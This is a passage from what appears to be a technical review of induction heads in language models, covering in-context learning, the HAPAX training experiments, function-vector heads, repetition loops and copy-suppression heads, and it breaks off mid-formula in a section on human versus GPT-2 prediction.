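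This goes beyond the correlation between induction heads and falling loss, because Wang and Murfet chose the tokens based on the circuit and then got the change they predicted. It also complicates the finding that repetition has no clear effect on the starting time. But choosing more repetitive passages changes the text a model reads, while extra weight makes it learn more from each repeat.

*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) estimates how much individual training samples contributed to the induction heads in Pythia models, and finds that a small share of samples had most of the influence. These samples were spread evenly through training, so no special batch triggered the change in these models. They are also common enough that a model does not depend on a handful of documents. When the experimenters stopped a model from learning from a random 95 percent of its samples, its induction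 scores still rose noticeably.

The circuit therefore explains which tokens become easier or harder to predict during the phase change, why an ordinary one-layer model doesn't go through it, and which tokens to reweight to prevent it. When the phase change happens depends on the batch size, the sequence length and how the text repeats. Researchers found those effects by training many models and measuring them, because the induction rule alone doesn't determine when it happens.

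## Does learning from context depend on copying?

The phase change improves a model's predictions late in a text, and much of that improvement comes from repeated tokens. The broader hypothesis of Olsson and colleagues is that induction heads carry out most in-context learning in large models, because they can also match items that are merely similar:

[A*][B*] … [A] → [B]

Here A* resembles A, and B* resembles B. For example, a French sentence might come just before its English translation. After the model writes the English word A, the head finds A*, the French word with the same meaning, attends to the next French word, B*, and raises the probability of B, the English equivalent of B*. Literal copying is the special case in which A* is identical to A and B* is identical to B.

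Researchers use the term "in-context learning" for two things. Olsson and colleagues meant that a model's predictions improve over the course of a text, which their in-context learning score measures. Many others mean few-shot learning, in which the prompt gives a few worked examples of a task and the model has to do the next one. Given "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", the model should continue with "Cairo". This task is abstractive, because the answer appears nowhere in the prompt. In an extractive task, such as naming the first of three listed words, the model can copy the answer from the prompt.

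### Heads that translate and match patterns

The most direct evidence for fuzzy matching comes from three heads in a 40-layer model with 13 billion parameters. Olsson and colleagues scored the heads on random tokens, then looked at how the heads behaved on more meaningful text.

| What the head does | Prefix-matching score | Copying score |
|---|---|---|
| Copies repeated text | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Helps translate between English, French and German | 0.85 | 0.20 |
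| Matches lines of the same type | 0.94 | 0.69 |

The translation head's attention moved step by step through the earlier version of a sentence, jumping where the word order differed. The head did not always raise the probability of the right word by itself, and Olsson and colleagues suspected that later layers had to process its output first.

One test of pattern matching used lines of two words, each followed by a colon and a number that depended on the types of word. "January bird" and "April fish" had the same number because both combine a month with an animal, while "grey bird" had a different one. At the colon after "January bird", the attention head being tested attended mainly to the "April fish" line, even though "grey bird" shares a word with the current line. Across similar problems, about 65 percent of the head's attention went to the correct positions. Attention spread evenly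 over the earlier numbers would put about 25 percent there, because the four types of line were equally common.

These heads show that one component can copy random tokens and also do something more abstract. But they are hand-picked examples, and Olsson and colleagues claimed only that they make the general hypothesis plausible. The pattern-matching head matches abstractly, but the number it retrieves is already in the prompt, so what it does is still similar to copying. Only the translation head contributes to an answer that isn't in the prompt, and its copying score is low.

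Naming a capital is harder to explain by fuzzy matching. "Egypt" resembles "Greece", so a head might attend to "Athens", but copying "Athens" would give the wrong answer. At best the head could indicate that the answer is a capital, and some other part of the model would have to supply "Cairo".

### Training without an incentive to copy

Removing heads from a trained model shows what that model uses, but not whether it had to learn copying before it could learn anything else. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, by Şahin and colleagues, tests this by changing the training.

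Their first attempts failed. When they penalized the attention pattern of induction heads, the model learned to copy anyway by attending one position further along. When they reset induction heads that had become strong, a model with 160 million parameters developed about three times as many induction heads as usual. So they removed the incentive to copy instead. They called this method HAPAX, after the linguistic term for a word that occurs only once in a text.

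HAPAX leaves a token out of the loss if it has already followed the same preceding token earlier in the text. In *k d p m k d p*, the second *d* and the second *p* are left out because *k d* and *d p* have already appeared. The second *k* still counts because *m k* has not appeared before. The model reads every token but isn't trained to predict the ones that an induction head could have predicted.

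Şahin and colleagues trained two models with 1 billion parameters on the same 41.7 billion tokens, one normally and one with HAPAX, which excluded 31.7 percent of the tokens from the loss. For comparison, they trained another model for 5,000 steps while excluding equally many tokens at random. They showed each model 25 random tokens followed by the first 24 of them again, and checked whether it predicted the 25th.

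| Training method | Accuracy on random repetition at step 5,000 (%) | Loss on new text at step 5,000 (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.7 | 2.67 |
| Random tokens excluded | 93.5 | 2.70 |
| HAPAX | 13.3 | 3.76 |

Losing nearly a third of the training signal made almost no difference in itself. What mattered was which tokens the model stopped learning from.

The phase change also disappeared. In the ordinary model, 12 of the 128 heads reached prefix-matching scores above 0.8 in a sudden burst. With HAPAX, only one head passed 0.8, and the rise was gradual, over 1,800 steps. Even heads that attended to the right place often failed to copy. Of the ten HAPAX heads with the highest prefix-matching scores, six lowered the probability of the correct token, compared with two in the ordinary model.

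Some prefix matching probably survived because previous-token heads also help with other tasks, such as joining the pieces of a word. Şahin and colleagues inserted the output of an early layer with a previous-token head, taken from a partly trained model, into an untrained model. The highest prefix-matching score among the untrained heads rose from 0.076 to 0.122, so even heads with random weights do a little prefix matching once they receive information about the previous token.

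### Abstractive tasks under HAPAX

If few-shot learning develops from copying, the HAPAX model should be bad at few-shot learning. Şahin and colleagues tested both fully trained models on 34 abstractive tasks, with five worked examples in each prompt. Some tasks have only a few possible answers, so the correct one often appears in the examples by chance. To rule this out, they ran every task again with examples that never contained the correct answer. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

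| Type of task | Number of tasks | Ordinary | HAPAX | Ordinary, answer excluded | HAPAX, answer excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters and spelling | 8 | 28.6 | 27.3 | 25.7 | 31.7 |
| Word forms and meanings | 4 | 30.3 | 39.8 | 30.3 | 39.9 |
| Knowledge | 11 | 18.1 | 18.8 | 12.4 | 21.4 |
| Translation into English | 8 | 4.3 | 6.1 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| Whole sentences | 3 | 39.2 | 9.4 | 4.7 | 18.1 |
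| All | 34 | 20.6 | 19.5 | 15.1 | 22.1 |

The ordinary model's small overall lead in the first comparison comes entirely from the three sentence tasks. On the other 31 tasks, HAPAX averaged 20.4 percent and the ordinary model 18.8 percent. The sentence tasks ask for a label, such as the sentiment of a review, and the ordinary model evidently got many answers right by repeating a label from the examples. When the correct label was missing from the examples, its accuracy on the sentiment task fell from 64.6 to 2.7 percent.

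The HAPAX model's lead with the answer excluded may come from a habit of avoiding repetition, so it doesn't prove that the model was better at working out the task. Its accuracy on the sentiment task rose from 17.4 to 36.8 percent when the examples no longer contained the answer. Understanding the task would not alone explain that rise, but avoiding repetition would, because every label in the examples was now wrong. HAPAX does seem to have produced this habit, since the model became less accurate at continuing repeated natural text as training went on.

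The translation tasks and the tasks on word forms and meanings are a fairer test, because excluding the answer hardly changed the results. The HAPAX model did better on both, although it had largely lost the ability to copy. It formed the past tense correctly 78.2 percent of the time, against 55.3 percent for the ordinary model. Its reluctance to repeat could still have helped by keeping it from copying a wrong answer from the examples.

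The timing supports the same conclusion. When the answer was excluded, the two models began to improve at similar points in training. In two further pairs of runs, with different random seeds and hardware, all the models stayed below 3 percent until step 3,000 and then improved together. The ordinary models had formed their induction heads long before then, but this gave them no visible head start.

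### How far the HAPAX result reaches

Most of the evidence comes from a single pair of 1-billion-parameter models. A pair with 2.8 billion parameters gave similar results. HAPAX scored 25.2 percent against 23.0 for ordinary training, and 30.3 against 18.4 with the answer excluded. Accuracy was also low. Neither 1-billion-parameter model translated more than about 2 percent of Polish words correctly, and comparisons at such low accuracy are weak evidence about abilities that appear only in stronger models.

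HAPAX also reduced copying without eliminating it. At the end of training, accuracy on random repetition was 66 percent lower than the ordinary model's, a smaller gap than at step 5,000. Some of the abstractive tasks may reward a kind of copying that HAPAX permits. For instance, the plural "apples" begins with "apple", and a model trained with HAPAX still benefits from repeating a single token when the token before it is different.

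The most important limit is that HAPAX excludes only exact repeats, so a head could still learn fuzzy matching, such as matching a French word with its English equivalent. Şahin and colleagues tried a stricter version that also excluded near-repeats, such as "National" with and without a space in front. This removed 52.5 percent of the tokens from the loss, and copying accuracy was 89 percent below the ordinary model's. Average accuracy on the abstractive tasks fell to 10.9 percent, or 12.8 percent with the answer excluded, although translation improved to 7.9 percent. The drop could mean that fuzzy matching matters for the other tasks, or merely that the model had lost more than half of its training signal. There was no control run with 52.5 percent of tokens excluded at random, which could have distinguished these explanations.

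The result is therefore strong evidence that few-shot learning doesn't have to begin with the sudden formation of literal induction heads, but it is much weaker evidence against the idea that models learn from context by comparing similar items.

### What the in-context learning score measures

In the HAPAX model, the score that Olsson and colleagues used also stopped tracking few-shot learning. It had jumped in the ordinary model when induction heads formed, but in the HAPAX model it got worse during training even as few-shot learning improved. In the two further runs, it stayed near zero for the first 1,800 steps and then turned negative, meaning that the model predicted the 500th token of a text less well than the 50th. This makes sense for a model that is bad at repetition, because tokens late in a text are more likely to repeat something earlier.

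Şahin and colleagues then recalculated the score using only texts in which an induction head could not have predicted either the 50th or the 500th token. The ordinary model's sudden jump disappeared and the HAPAX model did no worse than the ordinary one, so literal copying had dominated the original score.

The earlier ablations still show that induction heads account for nearly all of the in-context learning score in small attention-only models. But they are weaker evidence about few-shot learning, because the score can rise without any gain in few-shot learning and can fall while few-shot learning improves.

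### Heads that carry the task

Models also contain heads that seem better suited to abstractive tasks. Todd and colleagues introduced a way to find them in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023). One runs a model on many prompts for the same task, such as giving antonyms, and averages each head's output. The average should keep what the prompts have in common, which is the task, and lose most of what is specific to each word. One then shuffles the answers in the examples, so that they no longer demonstrate the task, and inserts the average output of a single head:

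function-vector score = probability of the correct answer with the insertion − probability without it

Heads with high scores are called function-vector heads. Adding up their average outputs gives a function vector, which can make a model produce antonyms even when the prompt contains no examples of antonyms.

On few-shot prompts, these heads attend mostly to the answers in the examples, much as induction heads would. But when Todd and colleagues tested GPT-J, an open model, on repeated random tokens, only some of the high-scoring heads showed the induction pattern. A head's attention on few-shot prompts is therefore not enough to tell whether it is an induction head.

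Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. In seven models, the top 2 percent of heads by induction score and the top 2 percent by function-vector score did not overlap. In the other five, the overlap was 5 to 15 percent. The two scores are still related, since a typical function-vector head has a higher induction score than 90 to 95 percent of all heads.

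Yin and Steinhardt tested which heads models relied on by replacing the outputs of 1 to 20 percent of the heads with their averages and measuring accuracy on 19 tasks. Removing function-vector heads reduced accuracy more than removing induction heads, especially in larger models. Removing induction heads also reduced accuracy more than removing random heads, as Crosbie and Shutova had found. But when Yin and Steinhardt left the top function-vector heads in place, removing induction heads from models with more than a billion parameters reduced accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while keeping the top induction heads still caused a large drop.

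Unlike few-shot accuracy, the in-context learning score depended more on induction heads than on function-vector heads in models with more than 345 million parameters, though the difference shrank as models grew. Like HAPAX, the ablations show that few-shot accuracy and the score measure different things.

Some of the heads Crosbie and Shutova removed may therefore have mattered because they carried the task rather than because they copied. Their attention-blocking experiment doesn't show which explanation is right, because function-vector heads also attend to labels in the examples. But the answer to their letter task was always one of the labels in the prompt, so copying could have been more useful there than in an abstractive task. Experiments that spare the overlapping heads will also underestimate the importance of induction if those heads both copy and carry the task.

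Ablating a group of heads can also mislead because a group whose removal seems harmless may contain strong contributions that cancel out. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, gave three small models four labeled pairs of digits and had them label another pair. In one version, the label was A if the digits added up to more than 7 and B otherwise. Among the heads that responded to the examples, some supported the correct label and others opposed it. Removing the opposing heads raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points across six combinations of model and task. In one model, removing the supporting heads lowered the log probability of the correct label, relative to the wrong one, by 0.25 nats, and removing the opposing heads raised it by 0.29. Removing both had almost no effect. However, the models could barely do these tasks. The model in which the effects nearly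 canceled was right only 54.6 percent of the time, when guessing would give about 50.

How much induction heads matter also depends on how a model gets its layers. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) compared three models that each apply 36 layers to a text. One was an ordinary 3-billion-parameter transformer. Another started small and grew during training by duplicating its middle layers. The third applied one block of eight layers twice. Removing the heads with the highest induction scores harmed few-shot performance and predictions late in a text more in the grown and looped models than in the ordinary one. In the grown model, most strong induction heads came from heads that had formed early and were copied when the layers were duplicated. Function-vector heads remained important in these models too.

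### Copying words and copying meanings

Fuzzy matching explains translation better. The concept induction heads that Feucht and colleagues found do roughly what Olsson and colleagues had proposed, since they retrieve the meaning of an earlier word rather than its exact tokens. Feucht and colleagues named their dual-route model after a theory of reading in which people either sound out letters or recognize whole words. Some patients with brain damage lose the first route but keep much of the second. One read CANARY aloud as "parrot", much as a language model without its token induction heads paraphrases a sentence it should copy.

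The ablations separated the two routes fairly cleanly. Llama-2-7b needs its token induction heads to copy nonsense, but without them it could still translate words and produce synonyms and antonyms. It did worse on those tasks when its concept induction heads were ablated instead. The separation was weaker for single-token words, where token induction heads may also help with meaning.

Feucht and colleagues also took the outputs of concept induction heads from a prompt that asked for the Italian translation of the Spanish word for "child" and inserted them into a prompt that asked for the Chinese translation of a Japanese word with a different meaning. The model then wrote the Chinese word for "child". When they moved the outputs of function-vector heads from a French-to-English prompt into a German-to-Russian one, the model still translated the original German word, but into English. So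 in translation, concept induction heads carry the meaning of the word, and function-vector heads carry the instruction about what to do with it.

A literal induction head does neither job. Olsson and colleagues stressed that the same heads copy random tokens and perform the more abstract tasks. But in the models that Feucht and colleagues tested, the heads that best copied tokens were mostly not the ones that best copied concepts, and the two scores were uncorrelated. Exceptions included a head in Llama-2-7b that ranked third for copying tokens and also attended to the ends of whole words. The translation head from 2022 may have been another. Such heads are too few to support the claim that literal induction heads account for most learning from context.

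### Do induction heads develop into other heads?

Induction heads could still matter as a stage in a model's development. Yin and Steinhardt followed individual heads through the training of seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads had high induction scores earlier in training, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. No head changed from a function-vector head to an induction head. Few-shot accuracy also began to improve at about the time induction heads appeared.

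Yin and Steinhardt consider two explanations. The first is that induction is a simple early version of the function-vector mechanism, and that a head stops doing induction once it has learned something better. This fits the one-way change, but some function-vector heads never had a high induction score. The second is that function-vector heads combine induction with something else, and their induction scores fall only because they split their attention among more purposes. If so, function-vector heads with no induction behavior should matter less, but removing them does substantial damage.

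The evidence for concept induction heads is more mixed. Feucht and colleagues found that some of the best of these heads in OLMo-2-7b started out copying tokens, but the pattern was less clear in Pythia-6.9b.

A head's training history can't show that its early induction stage was necessary. Induction is easy to learn and improves predictions immediately, so a head that is good at attending to earlier examples may learn it first and change function later. HAPAX comes closer to testing whether that stage is necessary, because it largely removes it. Function-vector heads and concept induction heads formed anyway, and removing the function-vector heads still damaged performance on abstractive tasks.

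Experiments on a much smaller transformer suggest another path. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Meta Learning Induces Multi-Phase Circuit Emergence*, trained a two-layer model on three tasks, each of which paired the same items with different labels. A prompt gave four labeled items from one task and then asked about an item that need not be among them, so the model had to work out which task it was doing. Its accuracy rose in three steps:

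1. At 30 to 40 percent, the model ignored the examples and guessed among the labels that the item had in the three tasks.
2. At about 75 percent, it used the labels in the examples but not the items they belonged to. This helps by elimination. Suppose there are only two tasks, no two items share a label within a task, and the item is "red" in one task and "blue" in the other. If "red" already belongs to a different item in the prompt, the answer must be "blue".
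3. At 100 percent, the first layer joined each label to the item before it, and the second layer used these pairs to identify the task.

The first layer in the last step does the same job as a previous-token head, but nothing afterward copies a label from the prompt. So a model can reuse half of the induction circuit for few-shot learning without ever having had the half that copies. This may also be why function-vector heads resemble induction heads, since both rely on information about which answer belongs to which example.

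HAPAX does not rule out induction as a useful stage of training. One head still reached a high prefix-matching score, and weak induction might be enough to help other heads start forming. The main run also followed the Pythia training setup but ended at step 19,900, soon after function-vector heads appear in the Pythia models. It is unknown whether a model that skipped the induction stage would have equally good function-vector heads after 143,000 steps.

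## Why do models sometimes loop and sometimes refrain from copying?

Language models sometimes get stuck repeating the same words. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) describes two forms. In a tight loop, the model repeats a short phrase until it reaches its length limit. In a collapsing list, it keeps adding entries, many with the same answer. According to *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025), looping became less severe as models grew and their instruction data improved, then returned in reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer. That reasoning often involves backtracking and rechecking, which give a model many chances to repeat itself.

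The induction rule has no stopping point, so it seems bound to produce loops. But models don't copy in most of the places where they could, and this is usually correct, because most repeated tokens in the web pages that Aoyama and colleagues analyzed were followed by something different than before.

### How repetition reinforces itself

Suppose a model has read 2,000 tokens of varied text and then writes the same 25-token passage again and again. As in the earlier examples, a match scores 6, everything else scores 0, and full attention to a token raises its logit by 15. Each finished copy of the passage contains one match for the current token and 24 positions that don't match. After n copies, the share of attention on the matches is

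attention = n e^6 / (n e^6 + 2,000 + 24n)

The last column of the table assumes that 50,000 other tokens have logits near zero and that only the head favors the repeated token.

| Copies so far | Attention on matches (%) | Increase in logit | Probability of the repeated token (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | 2.5 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 49 | 7.3 | 3 |
| 20 | 76 | 11.5 | 66 |
| 100 | 90 | 13.5 | 94 |

Each copy makes the next one more likely. But the head barely raises the probability of the second copy, so in this example something else has to start the loop before the head can sustain it. A model with several induction heads, or with heads that match on more than one token, would get stuck in a loop much sooner.

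Whether the loop lasts also depends on how the program picks tokens. In greedy decoding, it always picks the most likely token, so one with a probability of 66 percent is certain to be chosen. If the program picks at random according to the probabilities, even 94 percent per token gives only a 21 percent chance of repeating all 25 tokens. At 99.9 percent per token, the chance is about 98 percent.

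*Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023) finds this kind of self-reinforcement in large language models, even for single tokens. *LoopGuard* (2026) describes the resulting state as hard to escape and low in entropy, meaning that nearly all the probability is on one or a few tokens. The induction circuit would produce both effects, but so would any other mechanism that responds to repetition.

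### Natural and induced loops

One way to test whether the circuit is responsible is to compare loops that arise on their own with loops that a model can only have copied. Researchers did this with Pythia-1.4b, an open model with 1.4 billion parameters. They gave it about 16,000 openings from the Pile, its training data, and used greedy decoding. The model ended up repeating itself in 82.5 percent of cases.

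They then induced the same repetitions without the original openings by using the repeated text itself as the prompt. For example, after the line "Justice League Doom Movie 720p HD Free Download", the model had begun to repeat a similar line about *Mortal Kombat: Legacy*. The induced prompt was just the *Mortal Kombat* line. All of the induced prompts led to repetition, so the output was the same in both conditions and any differences had to be in how the model produced it.

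In natural loops, the model gave its chosen tokens high probability from the earliest cycles, with low entropy, and many attention heads across the network were active early on. In induced loops, the model's confidence started low and rose sharply around the second cycle, when a few heads became strongly active. This fits induction heads, which need an earlier copy to match. They cannot explain high confidence during the first cycle of a natural loop, when there is nothing yet to repeat.

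The heads involved in induced repetition gradually specialized during training, while natural repetition appeared early and had no clearly defined circuit. In natural loops, attention went disproportionately to low-information tokens, such as line breaks. The researchers suggest that the model falls back on natural repetition when it finds nothing useful in the text.

Induced and natural loops also responded differently to top-p sampling, which picks only among the most likely tokens whose probabilities together reach a chosen total, p. When the prompt already contained several cycles, induced loops stayed close to the greedy version even at high p. Natural loops also kept repeating, but the repeated words changed. With p at 0.2, for example, the opening about the *Justice League* led to a loop about that movie instead of *Mortal Kombat*.

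The researchers infer at least two partly independent mechanisms from these differences. The evidence is mostly correlational, since the comparison shows which heads are active but not which are necessary for the loop. Natural openings also vary much more than induced prompts, so averaging over them could hide several small circuits and make the activity look diffuse.

The two mechanisms probably interact. In later cycles, the model became highly confident in both conditions, and head activity in natural loops leveled off or fell. By then a natural loop has produced the kind of text that induction heads match, so a fallback could start the loop and the induction circuit could then take over. Model size also matters. Pythia-70m looped after 98.9 percent of natural openings and relied on the same two heads in both conditions. Pythia-6.9b looped after 83.1 percent, about as often as the 1.4-billion-parameter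 model, but the researchers had to run it at reduced numerical precision, which makes its head activity harder to interpret.

### Weakening the induction heads

Removing induction heads made GPT-2 small more repetitive, which is the opposite of what we would expect if these heads caused most repetition. Ablating the six strongest induction heads raised a measure of how often tokens recur within a short window by 0.31 on average, while ablating other heads lowered it by 0.02. Restoring the induction heads' original outputs undid nearly all of the increase. For the prompt "The capital of India is", ablating the induction heads changed the model's top prediction from "home" to "India".

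The measure counts any nearby repeat, so it can rise without the model entering a loop. Repetition also peaked when about four heads were missing and then declined. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that induction heads are the main source of repetition. Induction heads normally help a model continue with a word that fits the earlier text, and without that help the model may repeat whatever word it has just read.

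Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Induction Head Toxicity Mechanistically Explains Repetition Curse in Large Language Models*, argued that induction heads drive loops by drowning out the other heads. They asked assistant models to repeat a word between 2 and 512 times, and the models often ran far past the requested number, much as Qwen3.5 did when copying 300 identical letters. To measure dominance, they calculated

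τ = total influence of the induction heads / total influence of all heads

In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, τ rose sharply while the model repeated a word and stayed fairly low on ordinary test questions. But Wang and colleagues had selected these heads, the top 2 percent, for their influence on a copying task. Repeating a word also involves copying, so one would expect the same heads to dominate. Their proof that dominance sustains itself has a similar weakness, because it assumes the induction heads already put nearly all the probability on one token.

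Wang and colleagues also weakened the heads progressively as the output grew longer. This stopped the model from repeating more than requested, whereas halving the heads' output throughout did not. But the paper reports about 119 repetitions for a request of 512, which doesn't fit its statement that the model followed such requests accurately. Wang and colleagues later withdrew the paper. Even if its results hold, they concern repetition that a user asked for, and the Pythia comparison suggests that such loops work differently from natural ones.

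Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, found that models asked to repeat a single word often drift into unrelated text, because a long repetition disrupts the circuit that normally directs much of the attention to the first token.

### Repetition neurons

Some of the components behind loops are outside the attention heads altogether. Hiraoka and Inui (2024), in *Repetition Neurons*, looked for them among neurons, the individual units in the feed-forward part of each layer. They collected 1,000 texts from each of four models in which the model had fallen into a loop, and scored every neuron by

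Δ = average activation in the 30 tokens after the loop began − average activation in the 30 tokens before

A few neurons had much higher scores than the rest, and they became more active as a loop continued. Most were in the last layer, with a second group in the middle layers.

A neuron could score high because it responds to loops, without causing them, so Hiraoka and Inui also changed the neurons' activity. Switching off the highest-scoring neurons at the start of a loop reduced the number of looping texts by up to 25 percent, and by up to 35 percent with the best settings. Switching off random neurons had a smaller effect. Hiraoka and Inui attribute roughly 30 percent of the repetition problem to these neurons and leave the rest unexplained.

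Activating the neurons in texts that had not looped made many of those texts loop. In one example, Gemma-2B was writing about stainless steel sink drains. It finished its sentence normally, then began repeating sentences from before the intervention. The neurons therefore seem to promote copying of earlier text, not just the use of common words. But activating random neurons also produced many loops, so models may tend to repeat themselves when their internal state is disturbed in almost any way.

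Hiraoka and Inui then checked whether the repetition neurons were in the same layers as the induction heads. In Gemma-2B, the two distributions shared two peaks, although induction heads were most numerous in the 14th of 18 layers and repetition neurons in the last. In Pythia-2.8B and LLaMA-3.2-3B, the distributions did not align strongly. In all three models, some peaks in the number of repetition neurons coincided instead with heads that attend to an earlier copy of the current token, the first step in pointer arithmetic.

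Sharing a layer is weak evidence that neurons and induction heads are connected. Neurons in the last layer could respond to induction heads several layers earlier, and neurons in the same layer as an induction head might have nothing to do with it. Removing the induction heads and checking whether the neurons still respond to loops would test the connection directly.

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) reached a similar result in *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective*, using features, which are directions in a model's vectors, instead of single neurons. In GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, they found features in the middle and final layers that increased repetition when amplified. They chose the features for this effect, so the finding that switching them off reduced repetition is more informative.

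### Training data or circuitry

Another explanation is that loops come from the training data. Vera Zúñiga (2026) recounts in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* that earlier researchers trained GPT-2 on texts sorted by how repetitive they were. The model repeated itself more when the training text was more repetitive, and less when it was prevented from attending to repeated words during training. The two explanations are compatible, since repetition in the training text also determines whether induction heads form.

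Vera Zúñiga tested 17 existing models to see whether those trained on the same data at about the same size would behave alike. Each model received two random tokens and predicted the next one. It then received only the latest two tokens and predicted again, repeating this step. Vera Zúñiga ran the test from 96 starting pairs and recorded how often a model ended up repeating one token forever.

Results differed greatly among transformers trained on the Pile. Pythia-160m settled on a self-repeating token from 43 percent of the starts, and GPT-Neo-125m from 5 percent. Across sizes, Pythia models with 70 million to 1 billion parameters settled from 37 to 80 percent of the starts, while GPT-Neo models with up to 2.7 billion never exceeded about 5 percent.

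The models were more alike in where their runs ended up than in whether they stayed there. In Pythia-160m, 43 percent of runs ended at a line break, and nearly all of these kept producing line breaks. In RWKV-4-169m, a recurrent model of similar size, 47 percent of runs ended at a line break, but none stayed there. Vera Zúñiga suggests that the training data may determine where a run ends up, and something in the trained weights may determine whether the model repeats that output.

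That "something" need not be the induction circuit. With only two tokens in context, an induction head finds a match only if they are the same, so it could help continue a run of line breaks but could not produce the first one. RWKV has no attention heads. The models also differ in tokenizer, training schedule and data order, any of which could matter.

The procedure also differs greatly from ordinary text generation. When Vera Zúñiga gave the models the last 16 tokens as context, four of six no longer settled on a repeating token from any start. The comparison therefore cannot overturn the training experiments, which changed the data and measured the effect on generated text. It does show that a model's training data and size are not enough to predict this kind of repetition.

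### Copy suppression

Some attention heads directly suppress copying. In 2023, McDougall, Conmy and Rushing studied head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 small, counting from zero. Given "All's fair in love and", the intact model predicts "war", but it predicts "love" when this head is removed.

The head lowers the probability of "love" in three steps:

1. Earlier layers begin to predict "love", which has already appeared in the sentence. The vector at the current position then contains information about this likely output.
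2. The head compares the predicted token with the earlier tokens and attends to the matching one, "love".
3. The head's OV circuit lowers the logit of the token it attends to, so "war" comes out ahead.

A copy-suppression head looks for earlier occurrences of the likely next token, rather than of the current token as an induction head does. It then lowers the probability of the token it finds, whereas an induction head raises the probability of the token it copies.

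McDougall and colleagues tested how much of the head's behavior this account explains by keeping only the parts of the head's computation that the account describes. On ordinary web text, this changed the model's predictions 23.1 percent as much as removing the head entirely, so they say the account explains 76.9 percent of what the head does. A second head, in layer 11, also suppresses copying, but less strongly.

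Such heads probably help a model because its copying components raise the probability of repeated words too much. An earlier word is often a reasonable guess, and many heads can raise its probability at once. A late head that responds to the combined prediction can correct the excess, whichever heads caused it. GPT-2 small can still copy random sequences because the induction heads raise the copied token's logit so far above the others that it stays highest even after suppression lowers it.

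Copy suppression acts on right and wrong answers alike. *Interpretability in the Wild* had already found the same two heads suppressing the correct name in its task. *Tracing Facts or Just Copies?* examined prompts that contradict something the model has learned, such as a passage that gives Sydney as the capital of Australia. The paper concludes that the heads that seem to favor the fact over the copied falsehood do so through general copy suppression. Such a head helps "Canberra" only because "Sydney" is already in the text, and it would suppress "Canberra" if the passage had given that instead.

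### Adding up the contributions

A model copies only when the combined contributions of its components favor the copied token. Suppose that in the sentence about love and war, copying heads put "love" ahead of "war" by 1.5 logits, the rest of the model puts "war" ahead by 0.5, and copy suppression lowers "love" by 2. "War" then leads by 1, which makes it about 2.7 times as likely as "love". Without the suppression, the same contribution from the copying heads would leave "love" ahead by 1, or about 2.7 times as likely as "war".

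Removing the copying heads in this example would change the result by less than 1.5, because the suppression head would also contribute less once "love" was no longer a likely prediction. An ablation can therefore understate how much a head contributes to copying when another head counteracts it. This interaction also makes it hard to predict behavior by measuring each head separately and adding up the results.

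An induction head's contribution also varies with context. *France or Spain or Germany or France* (2026) studied sentences that name the same option twice for a reason. In Llama-2-7b, induction heads' attention to the earlier mention depended on whether the sentence called for repeating it. The simple rule depends only on a matching token, so it would predict no such difference.

An induction head gives a model a tendency to copy, but we can't predict from the head alone whether the model will loop or write something new. We also need to know how far the repeated token's logit is above the next highest logit after every component has contributed.

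A repetition penalty, the usual remedy for loops, lowers the score of every token that has already appeared. It is a crude form of copy suppression, applied after the model has finished its computation. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* reports that penalties of 1.15 or more reduced looping in several cases. But raising the penalty to 1.30 ruined one model's code, which has to reuse the same symbols constantly. On one prompt asking for a Rust program, 22 of 30 attempts ran to the maximum length with increasingly broken syntax. The code was unaffected at 1.15, and a larger model had no such trouble in the Rust tests, perhaps because its correct tokens already scored further above the alternatives.

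## Do models copy when copying serves no apparent goal?

An induction head makes the earlier continuation more likely regardless of the text's purpose, while people usually copy for a reason. To tell whether a model's copying depends on a goal, we have to look at what the copying would achieve.

When a user requests a copy, as in the tests with phone books and strings of letters, an account based on goals predicts copying just as the circuit does. Failures don't show which account is right either. *When Copying Is Hard* (2026) finds that models still often make mistakes when asked to copy long passages, but a person who was willing to copy them and had a poor memory would also make mistakes.

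In other cases nobody requests a copy, but there is no reason to avoid one, as when a base model finishes a random string that has begun to repeat. An observer can easily attribute a suitable goal afterward, such as continuing the pattern. Copying clearly fails to serve a goal only when it works against the evident purpose of the text or the instructions, for example when a model repeats a wrong answer in a quiz. Even then, one could argue that the model's goal is to predict the next token.

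### People and GPT-2 on repeated stories

*Humans and language models diverge when predicting repeating text* (Vaidya, Turek and Huth, 2023) compares how people and a model copy when there is no reason to avoid copying. The study gave 100 people and GPT-2 small the same task of predicting the next word. It used five passages of roughly 40 to 100 words from transcripts of spoken stories, each presented two to four times in a row. The participants saw one word at a time, for 400 milliseconds each. About every 13 words the text stopped, and they had ten seconds to type the next word with the last ten words in view. They knew that the text would repeat, but not where, and could earn a bonus for good performance.

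In the passage that Vaidya and colleagues analyzed word by word, the correlation across words between human and GPT-2 accuracy fell from 0.87 on the first presentation to 0.24 on the second and 0.05 on the third. People improved gradually, while GPT-2 predicted nearly every word correctly after a single presentation.

The correlation falls partly because, once a model gets almost every word right, its accuracy varies too little from word to word to correlate strongly with anything. The difference in accuracy is the more reliable result.

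To find the source of the difference, Vaidya and colleagues examined where GPT-2's heads attended. The attention pattern typical of induction heads became much stronger in the model's sixth layer. They then gave every head in a layer a preference for recent text by adding a bonus to its attention scores. For a token k places back, the new score is

new score = old score + α × k^(−exp(β))

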